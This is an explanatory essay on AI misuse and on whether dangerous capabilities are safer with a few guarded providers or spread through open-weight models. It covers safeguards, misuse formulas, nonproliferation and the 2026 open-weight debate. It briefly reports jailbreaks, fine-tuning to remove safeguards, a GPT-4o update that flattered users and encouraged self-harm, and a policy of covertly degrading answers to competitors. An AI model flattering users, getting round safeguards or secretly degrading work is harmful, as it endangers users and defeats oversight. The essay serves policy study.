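# How AI misuse threats change with who holds the capabilities

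## What it means for AI capability to be concentrated or spread out

AI misuse is the use of AI by someone who intends harm, for instance to defraud, manipulate or extort people, or to break into computers. How much misuse occurs, and who can stop it, depends partly on how many organisations build capable AI, how many offer access to it, and how many people can run it on their own machines. Researchers and policymakers disagree about whether dangerous capabilities are safer in a few hands or in many, and the answer may differ by type of misuse.

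A fraudster might want an email to a small firm's bookkeeper that sounds like the firm's director, mentions a real supplier and asks for an urgent transfer. A commercial chatbot and a small model on the fraudster's laptop may write much the same email, but the chatbot request goes to a company's servers. The chatbot may refuse. If it complies, the company's software may still flag the conversation, and the company can close the account. If the fraudster uses the laptop model, nobody else sees the exchange and there is no account to close. If that model refuses, a fraudster with some skill can retrain it.

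*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company offering a model over the internet can monitor requests, limit their rate and block a user at any time, whereas models that people host on their own hardware are hard or impossible to monitor. By early 2025, a personal computer could run a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of the field. Its makers used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

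### Misuse, models and providers

The company behind the chatbot is a provider, meaning an organisation that runs an AI model and sells or gives access to it, whether or not it built the model. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. A closed model is one whose weights are kept private, so users can reach it only through the provider's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A narrow system is an AI system for one task, such as cloning voices or writing tailored messages, and is often small enough to run locally.

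These categories overlap. An open-weight model on a laptop is also narrow if somebody has tuned it to write persuasive emails. A company that hosts an open-weight model on its servers can monitor its customers much as the maker of a closed model can.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes misuse from three other sources of harm. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that it will. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. The paper defines misuse as cases where the user intends harm and the developer does not want it. The condition about the developer suits a company planning safeguards for its own product, but it makes the definition too narrow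 for comparing who holds AI. It excludes developers who intend harm themselves, such as a programmer who builds a voice-cloning tool for fraud or a government that builds a model to intimidate its opponents. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) includes any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. This definition is more useful here because it covers both cases.

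### Three measures of concentration

People who say that AI is "concentrated" often mean different things. The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed placing AI futures on a spectrum, from a takeoff (a rapid rise in AI capability) inside one organisation to one that involves many organisations and countries. Matthew Barnett replies in *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* that this spectrum combines three separate measures. Development is concentrated when a small number of actors build most of the leading models; one could measure this by shares of computing power, revenue or research breakthroughs. Provision is concentrated when few organisations host models and offer them to users. Control is about who decides what the systems do, and ranges from a single government commanding all of them to billions of users each setting their own tasks.

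Development, provision and control of AI can each become more or less concentrated without the others changing. Suppose three companies build and host every leading model. If each company licenses its model to a hundred hosts, provision spreads out while development stays concentrated. If fifty laboratories start building leading models but sell them all through the same three hosts, only development spreads out. If a government orders the three companies to take instructions from it alone, control becomes concentrated in that government, even though the same companies still build and host the models. At the time of writing, Barnett saw development becoming concentrated, found moderately strong evidence that provision was consolidating, and thought control was still diffuse.

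A commenter on the post objected that development, provision and control are links in a chain, not separate dimensions. The commenter argued that whoever dominates development or provision can cut everyone else off, and during a takeoff probably would. If development and provision are both diffuse, control must be diffuse too, because controlling AI requires access to the hardware and software.

Barnett answered that people already do this by renting. Amazon owns the servers it rents out and has the final say in a dispute, but it depends on its customers' payments and could not use all those machines itself, so in practice customers decide what runs on them. Contracts and law could strengthen the user's position, as they do for the holder of a bank account. Barnett conceded that a government might have been in charge all along, because it could always have nationalised the companies. That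 would mean people had been mistaken about who had control, but the distinction would still hold.

The reply is much more persuasive about ordinary customers than about criminals. A host cannot afford to turn away most of its users, but it would lose almost no revenue by turning away a few thousand fraudsters. For misuse, then, the commenter is largely right that a provider has real power over a user, although the difficulty of telling a fraudster from a salesperson limits that power. The other half of the objection is weaker, since a state with authority over many separate firms could direct them all.

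### Four arrangements

The three measures allow a great many combinations. Four of them cover most of the argument about misuse.

In the first, a few providers offer closed models under guarded access, so they can screen and monitor users, refuse requests and cut people off. Shah and colleagues describe the safeguards involved. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers score conversations for likely harm, sometimes using the model's internal activity, and staff may audit outputs by hand. The provider can reserve dangerous capabilities for vetted users. It must also protect the weights, since a thief who copies them escapes every other safeguard. Removing a dangerous capability from the model would be better still, but the paper reports that this has so far proved elusive.

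In the second arrangement, many hosts and individuals run general open-weight models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safeguards on these models are much easier to remove than those on closed models: a malicious user can retrain the model for a harmful purpose, delete the code that filters its output, or undo its safety training. Most users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do so, and the worry is about the few who are highly motivated. The same report notes that attackers may also study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed ones. A developer cannot take back a release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says open-weight models "come with no undo button", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the risks as international and irreversible once the weights are out.

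Even so, not everyone who can download a model can run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Meta's largest open-weight model of the time, Llama 3.1 405B, needed at least eight data-centre chips, which cost more than $200,000, not including the servers. Someone without that money has to rent hardware or use a hosting service, which can monitor its customers. The ten most downloaded open-weight models also differ so much in capability that *Beyond the Binary* argues against assessing them as one class.

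A third possibility is many narrow systems, each doing one job. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives an early and full account of this possibility. It describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, meaning tasks that a system performs for a client, whereas much of the earlier work had imagined a single agent with its own goals. Translation is the standard example, because the job ends once the system has returned the translated text, however much the system knows about the world. Larger services coordinate smaller ones. Drexler expected translation, theorem proving, computer hacking and computer security to come from substantially distinct systems.

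Drexler warned that such services could empower bad actors, but also said they could help to detect and defend against them. Narrow services can still be concentrated, since one company could own every one of them in the world. Drexler held that automated AI development was compatible with both strong and weak centralisation. The third arrangement therefore requires both narrow systems and many holders.

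Since 2019, general language models have taken over many tasks that separate systems might have done, and much specialisation now consists of adapting a general model. This adaptation matters for misuse because it removes the need for skill. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of deepfake applications, which put a simple one-purpose interface on top of an image-generating model. People have used them to make sexual images of others without consent, and both the users and the victims have included minors.

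In the last arrangement, one provider or state dominates, and the danger shifts from the public to those in control. *Distribution*, a section of an AI safety textbook, distinguishes bottom-up misuse by members of the public, which grows as more people get access to advanced AI, from top-down misuse by officials and elites, which grows as control tightens. A small group in control of powerful systems could use them to lock in its own values. Guarded access depends on the provider's power to refuse or cut off users such as fraudsters, and a dominant provider could also use that power against journalists or rivals.

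In late 2026, AI capability is partly concentrated and partly spread out. A few companies sell the most capable models with safeguards, open-weight models reach similar capability some months later, and single-task applications use both kinds. No one company or state controls all of these, so someone who wants to do harm can choose among them.

### An accounting of harm

A rough formula helps to keep track of what each arrangement changes:

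harm per year = actors able to try × attempts by each × share not blocked × success rate × loss per success

In an invented example, a thousand fraudsters each try to send 10,000 scam emails a year using a chatbot, for a total of 10 million. The chatbot's provider stops half, and mail filters stop 80% of the rest, so one million get through. If one in 10,000 of those succeeds and each success costs the victim $1,000, the yearly loss is $100,000. If the fraudsters all switch to small models on their laptops, only the mail filters stop messages, and the loss doubles to $200,000. But if the small models write worse emails and only one in 20,000 succeeds, the loss is back to $100,000. Whether guarded access reduces losses therefore depends on how much worse the unguarded alternative is.

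Four of the five factors come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025). They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states, and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the probability of success and the damage. They had no factor for blocking because they assumed that attackers have full use of the AI, either by getting round a closed model's safeguards or modifying an open-weight model. That assumption suits a study of what AI could add to attacks, but it leaves out the effect of guarded access, which is meant to limit attackers' use of the AI.

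In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss. The increase was largest in amateur phishing, where AI helped personalise emails and gather information about targets. No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios. These results are weak evidence of how large the increase is, because human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and language models simulating experts supplied the rest. Where the two could be compared, the humans expected a much larger rise in risk, in places more than ten times larger. The tests of AI ability behind the estimates also covered hacking and software flaws but not deceiving people, which is central to phishing. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative.

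In 2018, Brundage and colleagues forecast that AI would change threats in three ways unless adequate defences appeared. It would expand existing threats, because more people could carry out attacks, they could do so at a higher rate, and more targets would be worth attacking. It would introduce new threats, such as convincing imitations of a person's voice, swarms of drones that no human team could steer, and attacks on the AI systems that defenders use. It would also make the typical attack more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

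Their account of phishing fits the formula. Ordinary phishing is profitable despite very low success rates because attackers send so many messages. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to its target, succeeds more often but takes skilled labour, so nobody could do it on a mass scale. Attackers had to trade the number of attempts against the success rate, and the authors expected AI to relax that trade-off. They also thought it would be difficult to limit the spread of AI software, since others often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks. However, they listed "central access licensing models" among the ideas worth exploring, and closed models offered through a provider's service are close to that.

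The table shows the expected direction of each arrangement's effect on the factors, compared with the other arrangements. None of the entries is a measurement.

| Arrangement | Pushes up | Pushes down |
|---|---|---|
| A few guarded providers | Success rate of those who slip past the guard, since the models are the strongest | Actors able to try; share not blocked |
| Open-weight models, many hosts | Actors able to try; share not blocked | Success rate, where the models are weaker |
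| Many narrow systems | Actors, since less skill is needed; attempts, since each is cheap | Success rate in attacks that need several different skills |
| One dominant provider or state | Loss per success; share not blocked, when the holder is the attacker | Actors able to try |

Attackers can choose among AI systems, so the share of attempts that get through depends on all the systems they can use rather than on any one provider. If a chatbot refuses a fraudster who then gets an equally good email from a model on a laptop, the refusal has delayed the fraudster by an hour without protecting the bookkeeper. A provider's count of refused requests is weak evidence of harm prevented unless one also knows where those users went next.

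Averages also mislead. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. Suppose that 1,000 amateurs each steal $1,000 a year and one capable group steals $50 million. The average is about $51,000 per attacker, far more than any amateur steals and far less than the group does. Stopping half the amateurs would save $500,000 out of $51 million. Multiplying averages is reliable only if the factors are unrelated, but skilled groups tend to succeed more often and choose richer victims. Calculating the harm separately for each kind of attacker and then adding the results avoids these problems.

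No such repair works for a single holder with great power. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), does not claim that the approach fits diffuse risks that work through cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market. A seizure of power also works through cascading effects. If a government that directs every major AI system turns them on its own citizens, the formula has only one actor and perhaps one attempt to count. Nothing blocks the attempt, because the attacker controls the safeguards, and no past record gives a success rate. The loss includes the courts, newspapers and rival parties that would have limited the next abuse, so later harms depend on the first and cannot simply be added to it. Going from two such holders to one would halve the number of actors but might well increase the danger,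 since each had been a check on the other.

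## The case for keeping dangerous capabilities with a few guarded providers

People who want dangerous AI capabilities to stay with a few guarded providers mostly worry about rare attacks that could each kill a great many people, above all attacks with engineered diseases, rather than about scam emails. Their remedy is usually called nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading beyond approved holders. When one successful attack could kill millions, average losses per year are a poor guide to the risk, and the main question is whether any attack succeeds at all.

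### Motive, ability and a single success

*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Dario Amodei, sets out the argument in unusual detail. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a company that sells access to the closed Claude models, reasons that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that the same person seldom has both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable career and a lot to lose. The loners who want to kill strangers mostly lack the skill and discipline. Even the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin gas in 1995, could not make a contagious weapon. A sufficiently capable model might guide an unskilled person through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support guides a customer. The ability would then no longer be confined mostly to people who are unlikely to use it.

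As a made-up example, suppose 30,000 people could make and release a dangerous pathogen, and each has a one in 100 million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of an attack that year is about 0.03%. If AI gives the same ability to 300 million people, each with the same odds of using it, the expected number of attacks rises to three a year, and the chance of a year without any is about 5%. "Even if this motive is extremely rare, it only has to materialize once," Amodei writes. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as the ability becomes widespread, but he worries about the cumulative risk across millions of people over several years.

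A developer cannot recall published weights, so it has to judge the danger correctly before releasing them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives this as the reason everything a developer does before an open release matters so much.

The step about ability is the hardest to establish. Sceptics said in 2023 that models added nothing to what a search engine could find. Amodei answers that some key steps and much practical know-how could never be found by searching, and that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. That is the company's own estimate, and it cannot ethically test the whole process. The objection he takes most seriously is that disturbed people may lack the motive, because they have no patience for months of laboratory work, fear infecting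 themselves, or want a kind of violence that a disease does not offer. He calls this flimsy protection and points to ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers, who prepared at length. This is a fair reply, but such groups are few, so far fewer people could try than gain the ability.

### Why biology may favour attackers

Wide access to a capability would be less worrying if defenders gained as much from it as attackers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology founder Alexandr Wang, proposes letting a technology with both civilian and harmful uses spread widely if it favours defence. If the technology favours attack but the harm stays local, the paper treats wide access as debatable. If it favours attack and the harm can grow to a catastrophe, the paper proposes limiting its spread.

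They put biology in the last group because a pathogen copies itself, while a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and distributed to a large population. Amodei makes the same point, and adds that much of the damage will come before any response unless the response is extremely fast. He sees some hope that early detection, air purification and faster vaccines might eventually shift the balance toward defence. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a post on an online forum, adds that an attacker who faces a society prepared for one pandemic can release two. The post asserts that spending on defence must therefore grow exponentially as threats multiply, but offers no derivation.

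Whether a computer attack favours the attacker or the defender depends on the target. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a frequently updated browser such as Chrome can be fairly resilient. Power and water systems may run for years with known flaws, because operators cannot stop them for repairs or because the software's maker has gone out of business. So the same skill at finding flaws might help those defending browsers and those attacking water systems. Amodei is more hopeful about defence against computer attacks than against biological ones, and thinks computer attacks are much less likely to kill people.

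### What a publisher of weights gives up

Two recent papers list the controls that a developer loses by publishing weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) is mainly by academics and safety researchers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so its agreement can't be explained as a closed-model company defending its product. The table combines the two lists.

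| Control | Provider of a closed model | Publisher of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying requests and answers | Runs filters on its own servers | Can supply filters, but users can switch them off |
| Monitoring | Can look for patterns of abuse | Cannot see what people do with their copies |
| Identity checks and bans | Can vet customers and close accounts | Has no accounts to close |
| Trained refusals | Limits how users can alter the model | Cannot stop users from training refusals away |
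| Marking AI output | Can add watermarks to what the model produces | Cannot stop users from removing them |
| Repairs | Can update the model for everyone | Depends on users choosing to install the update |
| Withdrawal | Can restore an older version or end the service | Cannot recall existing copies |

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report had more than three million downloads a month from one website. They also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual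 abuse material. This is good evidence that some people will use the freedom to modify models to do serious harm, but weaker evidence about mass killing, which needs much more than a model.

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an experiment in which removing text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning those capabilities later than methods applied after training. The best methods for making a trained model unlearn something withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Casper and colleagues find that filtering seems to work best on whole scientific fields, though one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. It works less well on general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, and they leave open whether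 it can separate knowledge of attacking computers from knowledge of defending them. If the method matures, a publisher may be able to remove dangerous capabilities most reliably in biology, where the case for guarded access is otherwise strongest.

Tse and colleagues draw a more moderate conclusion than the advocates of closed models. They would set a lower capability threshold for concern about open-weight models, since no later control will contain the risk, but they also count the benefits of release. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' data elsewhere, and researchers can examine it directly. They add that the largest models are expensive to run and retrain, which concentrates their misuse among well-resourced groups. This partly answers the worry about loners, as long as only very large models have the dangerous capability.

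A provider's safeguards can also fail. Amodei concedes that users can trick any model into answering requests it would normally refuse, so in 2025 Anthropic added a separate classifier to detect and block output related to biological weapons. In some models, such classifiers make up close to 5% of the cost of answering users.

### Compute security, information security and safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a three-part nonproliferation policy modelled on controls over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It targets what they call rogue actors, meaning terrorists and small pariah states. To deter rival superpowers, they rely instead on the threat of sabotage.

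Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI, and compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from rogue actors. Sellers would need licences that name each buyer, owners would report resales, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. The chips could also confirm their rough location and shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country. The argument for these controls is a reported correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests.

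For information security, companies would protect model weights and research ideas from theft and leaks by giving staff only the access they need, screening for insiders who might leak a model out of conviction, and sharing intelligence about threats with governments. Hendrycks and colleagues do not aim to keep weights from the most capable states, because they think doing so could take years and would drive away the Chinese researchers American companies depend on. They worry more about publication than about theft by a rival power, because published weights also reach terrorists. They therefore propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

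The third pillar, which the paper calls AI security, covers safeguards on publicly available models. Developers would combine trained refusals, filters, and "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when its internal activity relates to weapons. Customers would prove who they are, so that a virologist with a legitimate need could get answers that an anonymous account could not. Governments would test the safeguards, partly because much of the relevant weapons knowledge is classified. The paper favors making developers partly liable for serious misuse over licensing them, because good practice changes too fast for most agencies to follow.

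The pillars depend on one another. Safeguards work only while the weights are secure, and securing the weights matters less if a hostile group can buy enough chips to train its own model. The comparison with uranium works well for chips, which are physical objects from a handful of factories, but poorly for weights, which anyone who has them can copy at almost no cost. Chip controls also do little about a published model small enough to run on ordinary hardware.

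### When is a restriction warranted?

An argument based on pandemics does not justify restricting everything a criminal might use. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) offers a test for deciding which capabilities to restrict. It describes a "Misuse Chain" in which an actor acquires the capabilities, carries out the misuse and causes harm, and society responds. Society can restrict the capability at the start, limit the harm as it spreads, or punish offenders and compensate victims afterwards.

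Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to intervene late in the chain of events leading to misuse, because by then people know more about what the actor is doing. A question about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from the network's security staff, and the model's developer often cannot tell which. Restricting the capability itself becomes more attractive when later measures are not enough, the possible harm is large, and the restriction does little damage to legitimate use. Nuclear weapons clearly meet the first two conditions, since defence is difficult and retaliation is a terrible way to keep order.

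They also give a formula for what they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. In slightly simplified words:

tradeoff = (misuses ÷ uses) × (harm per misuse ÷ value per use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (effect on each misuse caught ÷ effect on each use caught)

Leaving aside the cost of running it, a restriction is worthwhile if the harm it prevents, divided by the value it destroys, is more than 1. In one invented example, a provider receives a million requests for business emails, 1,000 of them from fraudsters. Each fraudulent email does $50 of harm on average, and each honest one is worth $1. A filter that stops 80% of the fraudulent requests and 5% of the honest ones prevents $40,000 of harm and destroys about $50,000 of value, a ratio of 0.8. In a second invented example, the provider receives a million requests about dangerous viruses, one of them from a would-be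 attacker. Answering the attacker does $10 million of expected harm (a small chance of an enormous loss), and each honest answer is worth $100. A filter that has a 90% chance of stopping the attacker and blocks 1% of honest users prevents $9 million of expected harm and destroys about $1 million of value, a ratio of 9. A different guess about the attacker would change this second ratio a great deal.

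If the fraudsters whom the filter stops turn to an unguarded model, the last term shrinks, and so does the whole product. Withholding weights altogether is also poorly targeted, because it affects every honest person who needs the weights themselves. It is justified only if the harms are very large or a guarded service gives most of those people what they need.

Anderljung and Hazell reach different conclusions about tailored phishing and toxic chemicals. For phishing, they doubt that a developer can distinguish a fraudulent message from marketing, and think that screening incoming mail may work best, though a provider could still log suspicious requests and investigate repeat offenders. For toxic chemicals, they favour offering tools that could design them only through a monitored service. In 2021, two researchers reversed the scoring in MegaSyn, a drug discovery program, so that it rewarded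 toxicity. Within hours, an old laptop had produced a list of over 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than known chemical weapons. The researchers had built their tool from public data and software, so restricting access to a provider's service would not have stopped them. Anderljung and Hazell accept that rogue actors might train their own models, and suggest that checks on companies that synthesise chemicals probably matter more.

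### Anthropic's position in July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration was considering action against open models, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging it not to restrict them. Google and OpenAI, which compete with Anthropic in closed models, signed after initially abstaining. Anthropic did not sign, and critics including White House adviser David Sacks accused it of invoking safety to protect its business.

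Amodei replied in a statement on the website of Anthropic that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, and for that danger it does not matter whether anyone publishes the weights. His secondary fear was misuse in computer or biological attacks, together with models that do not behave as intended. There he did think open weights potentially riskier, but a ban on their use by American businesses would not help, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for three measures:

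- **Chip controls:** no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and a crackdown on smuggling and other workarounds.
- **Action against industrial-scale distillation:** measures to deter companies from distilling American models in bulk. Amodei said that the practice could bring China within a few months of the American frontier.
- **Mandatory safety testing:** tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models would be exempt.

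He agreed with much of the open letter, including its points about competition and customers' control. But he rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, for example, he worried that a capable model might quickly help someone weaponise a virus, while defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted testing to settle such questions, and said it would have to be global and include China.

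Closed-model companies have a commercial interest in restricting open models, because a free model of similar quality takes away customers. Amodei admitted that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this had never been his goal. His opposition to a ban is some evidence for that, and so are the sales Anthropic has given up. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports his statement that the company turned away firms under Chinese state control. However, the measures he supports could still hurt competitors. A month earlier, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) had proposed that the government be able to block a model that independent testers found too dangerous. If testers give credit for monitoring and account bans, a closed model could pass where an open-weight model with the same abilities failed.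 A neutral test could then work as a ban on the most capable open weights. That may be the right result, but it would also benefit Anthropic, so the case for it needs evidence from sources besides the company.

### How long, and in whose hands?

Advocates of guarded access differ over how long it should last. The forum post on offence-dominant weapons proposes making it permanent. The United States and China would hold a monopoly on the most dangerous capabilities and let everyone else use AI with those capabilities removed or locked. The post's author expects the cost of training a given level of AI to keep falling, which would make controls more intrusive and less effective the later they begin, and thinks a single cheap weapon without a defence would defeat any plan based on spreading AI widely. Hendrycks and colleagues also give no end date for their proposed ban on publishing AI with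 expert-level virology skills, but they reject a bid by one state to monopolise advanced AI, which they expect rivals to sabotage.

Others want to delay release. *Beyond the Binary* proposes withholding a model's weights until it meets concrete, testable safety criteria, and permanently if it cannot meet them. Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic had held its Mythos model back for four months for safety. Under Project Glasswing, selected organisations used an early version to repair their software. With a delay, providers have to guard the capability only for months, but the delay achieves little unless defenders use the time. Permanent restriction requires providers to guard the capability for as long as no defence exists, even as it gets cheaper to reproduce. Critics such as Helen Toner, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that this can work and put more weight on preparing society.

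Either version assumes that every holder keeps the capability guarded. If each has a 2% yearly chance of leaking or publishing it, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with five holders and 33% with twenty. The holders are also in different countries. In August 2025 OpenAI found that its gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of its leading closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. American restraint alone would not have kept that level of ability scarce. Amodei is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI but makes a partial exception for biological weapons, reasoning that even dictatorships do not want mass bioterrorism.

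Providers must also maintain their safeguards when doing so costs them money. Amodei fears that companies will drop their classifiers to save on running costs, each reasoning that its rivals may do the same, and concludes that voluntary promises will not be enough. Government enforcement would help, but it requires trust in the government. In his June essay, he wrote that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments, and asked for checks on both, including protection against political favouritism in decisions to block a model. The forum post assumes only that some of the few people in charge will care at least slightly about everyone else, and that AI will make it cheap for them to provide good lives for all. A commenter replied that powerful people also have an urge to dominate others, which is often stronger than their concern for them. Having fewer providers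 reduces the chance of a leak, but it also leaves fewer parties able to restrain a provider that abuses the capability.

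## The case for wide access and stronger defences

People oppose keeping dangerous capabilities with a few providers for two separate reasons. One is that openness itself makes AI safer, because more people can examine models, use them for defence and compete with the companies that build them. The other is that restriction cannot last, whatever its merits, so effort should go into resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand, limit and recover from attacks, whoever makes them. Many people hold both views, but someone who holds only the first would object to holding a model back for six months, since defenders would lose six months of use, while someone who holds only the second might welcome the time to prepare.

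### The July 2026 letter

On July 24, 2026, a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a group of technology companies published an open letter asking American policymakers to support open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), as the letter is titled, compares AI with software. In the 1980s some programmers began publishing source code that anyone could study and improve, and such code now supports most of the internet. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights once they release them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they do not think closed models are safe by default. Outsiders may break into closed models or misuse them, and the models may fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect. If most organisations depend on a few such models, each becomes a single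 point of failure.

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep working when a provider's service goes down. However, all copies of a popular open-weight model share its flaws. A trick that works against one copy will probably work against the others, and nobody can repair them all at once.

The letter also argues that a broad community of researchers will find weaknesses and develop safeguards. The comparison with software is loose on this point. A programmer can read published source code, find the faulty line and submit a fix. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way, so researchers mostly have to test a model's behaviour or experiment on its internal activity. Access to the weights makes much more of this valuable work possible. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and an attacker who wants to exploit the weakness will keep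 the old copy.

Competition is the third theme. The signatories expect open weights to lower prices, spread the gains from AI and keep customers from becoming locked into one provider. These effects bear on the danger that a dominant provider will abuse its position, though they don't stop fraudsters. Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* makes that case more directly. Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, takes the risk of computer and biological attacks seriously but objects that a handful of companies now decide who may work at the frontier. His example is a policy, which Anthropic reversed after criticism, that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. He wants a research commons with enough computing power for independent scientists to work at the frontier, on the principle that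 "Safety is error correction", but he does not want openness at all costs.

An activist whose government can order a provider to close accounts has an obvious reason to want a private copy of an open-weight model. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, overstates the case by describing these models as the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism.

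### Who signed, and what they gain

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, published the letter with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, the French AI developer Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 signatories. The later ones included Amazon, Google, OpenAI, the chipmakers AMD and Intel, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI.

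How a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. A chipmaker gains when people want to run more models, whoever trained them. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, notes that open weights could raise chip sales by spreading AI around the world. Cloud companies can charge customers to run an open-weight model that someone else paid to train. Many of the smaller signatories build products on other companies' models and want those models to be cheap.

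OpenAI and Google fit this pattern less well, since cheap open models compete with the closed ones they sell. But Google also rents out computing power, and OpenAI has published open-weight models. Axios adds that restrictions might raise the cost of AI and slow its adoption, which could hurt the leading laboratories too. Signing also did not commit anyone to publishing anything.

Besides opposing a ban, the signatories asked for public help with computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and a legal distinction between ordinary distillation and unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models. Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, was surprised only by the defence of distillation. Distillation can transfer capability from closed models to open ones, and Amodei's reply three days later called for a crackdown on industrial-scale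 distillation. The commercial interests behind the letter are at least as large as Anthropic's on the other side, so the number of signatures is little evidence that the letter's claims about safety are true.

### Why restriction may not last

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, make the second argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Their earlier *AI as Normal Technology* proposed resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks. The newer essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers may force governments to stop companies from selling some products.

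They call a government measure extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking through emergency powers and executive orders. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because it is hard to build a bomb without enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such physical bottleneck in AI. They note that the main techniques are well known and expect rival states to match the frontier within months. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly reports that most assessments suggest China either already has models with the newest hacking skills or will have them in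 slightly less than a year.

Advanced chips look like an exception. Kapoor and Narayanan consider American export controls on chips a modest measure on which reasonable people can differ. They think the controls do far less to keep a capability from the public, because people can download open-weight models or pay for access to closed ones. Joe Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is somewhat more hopeful. He accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

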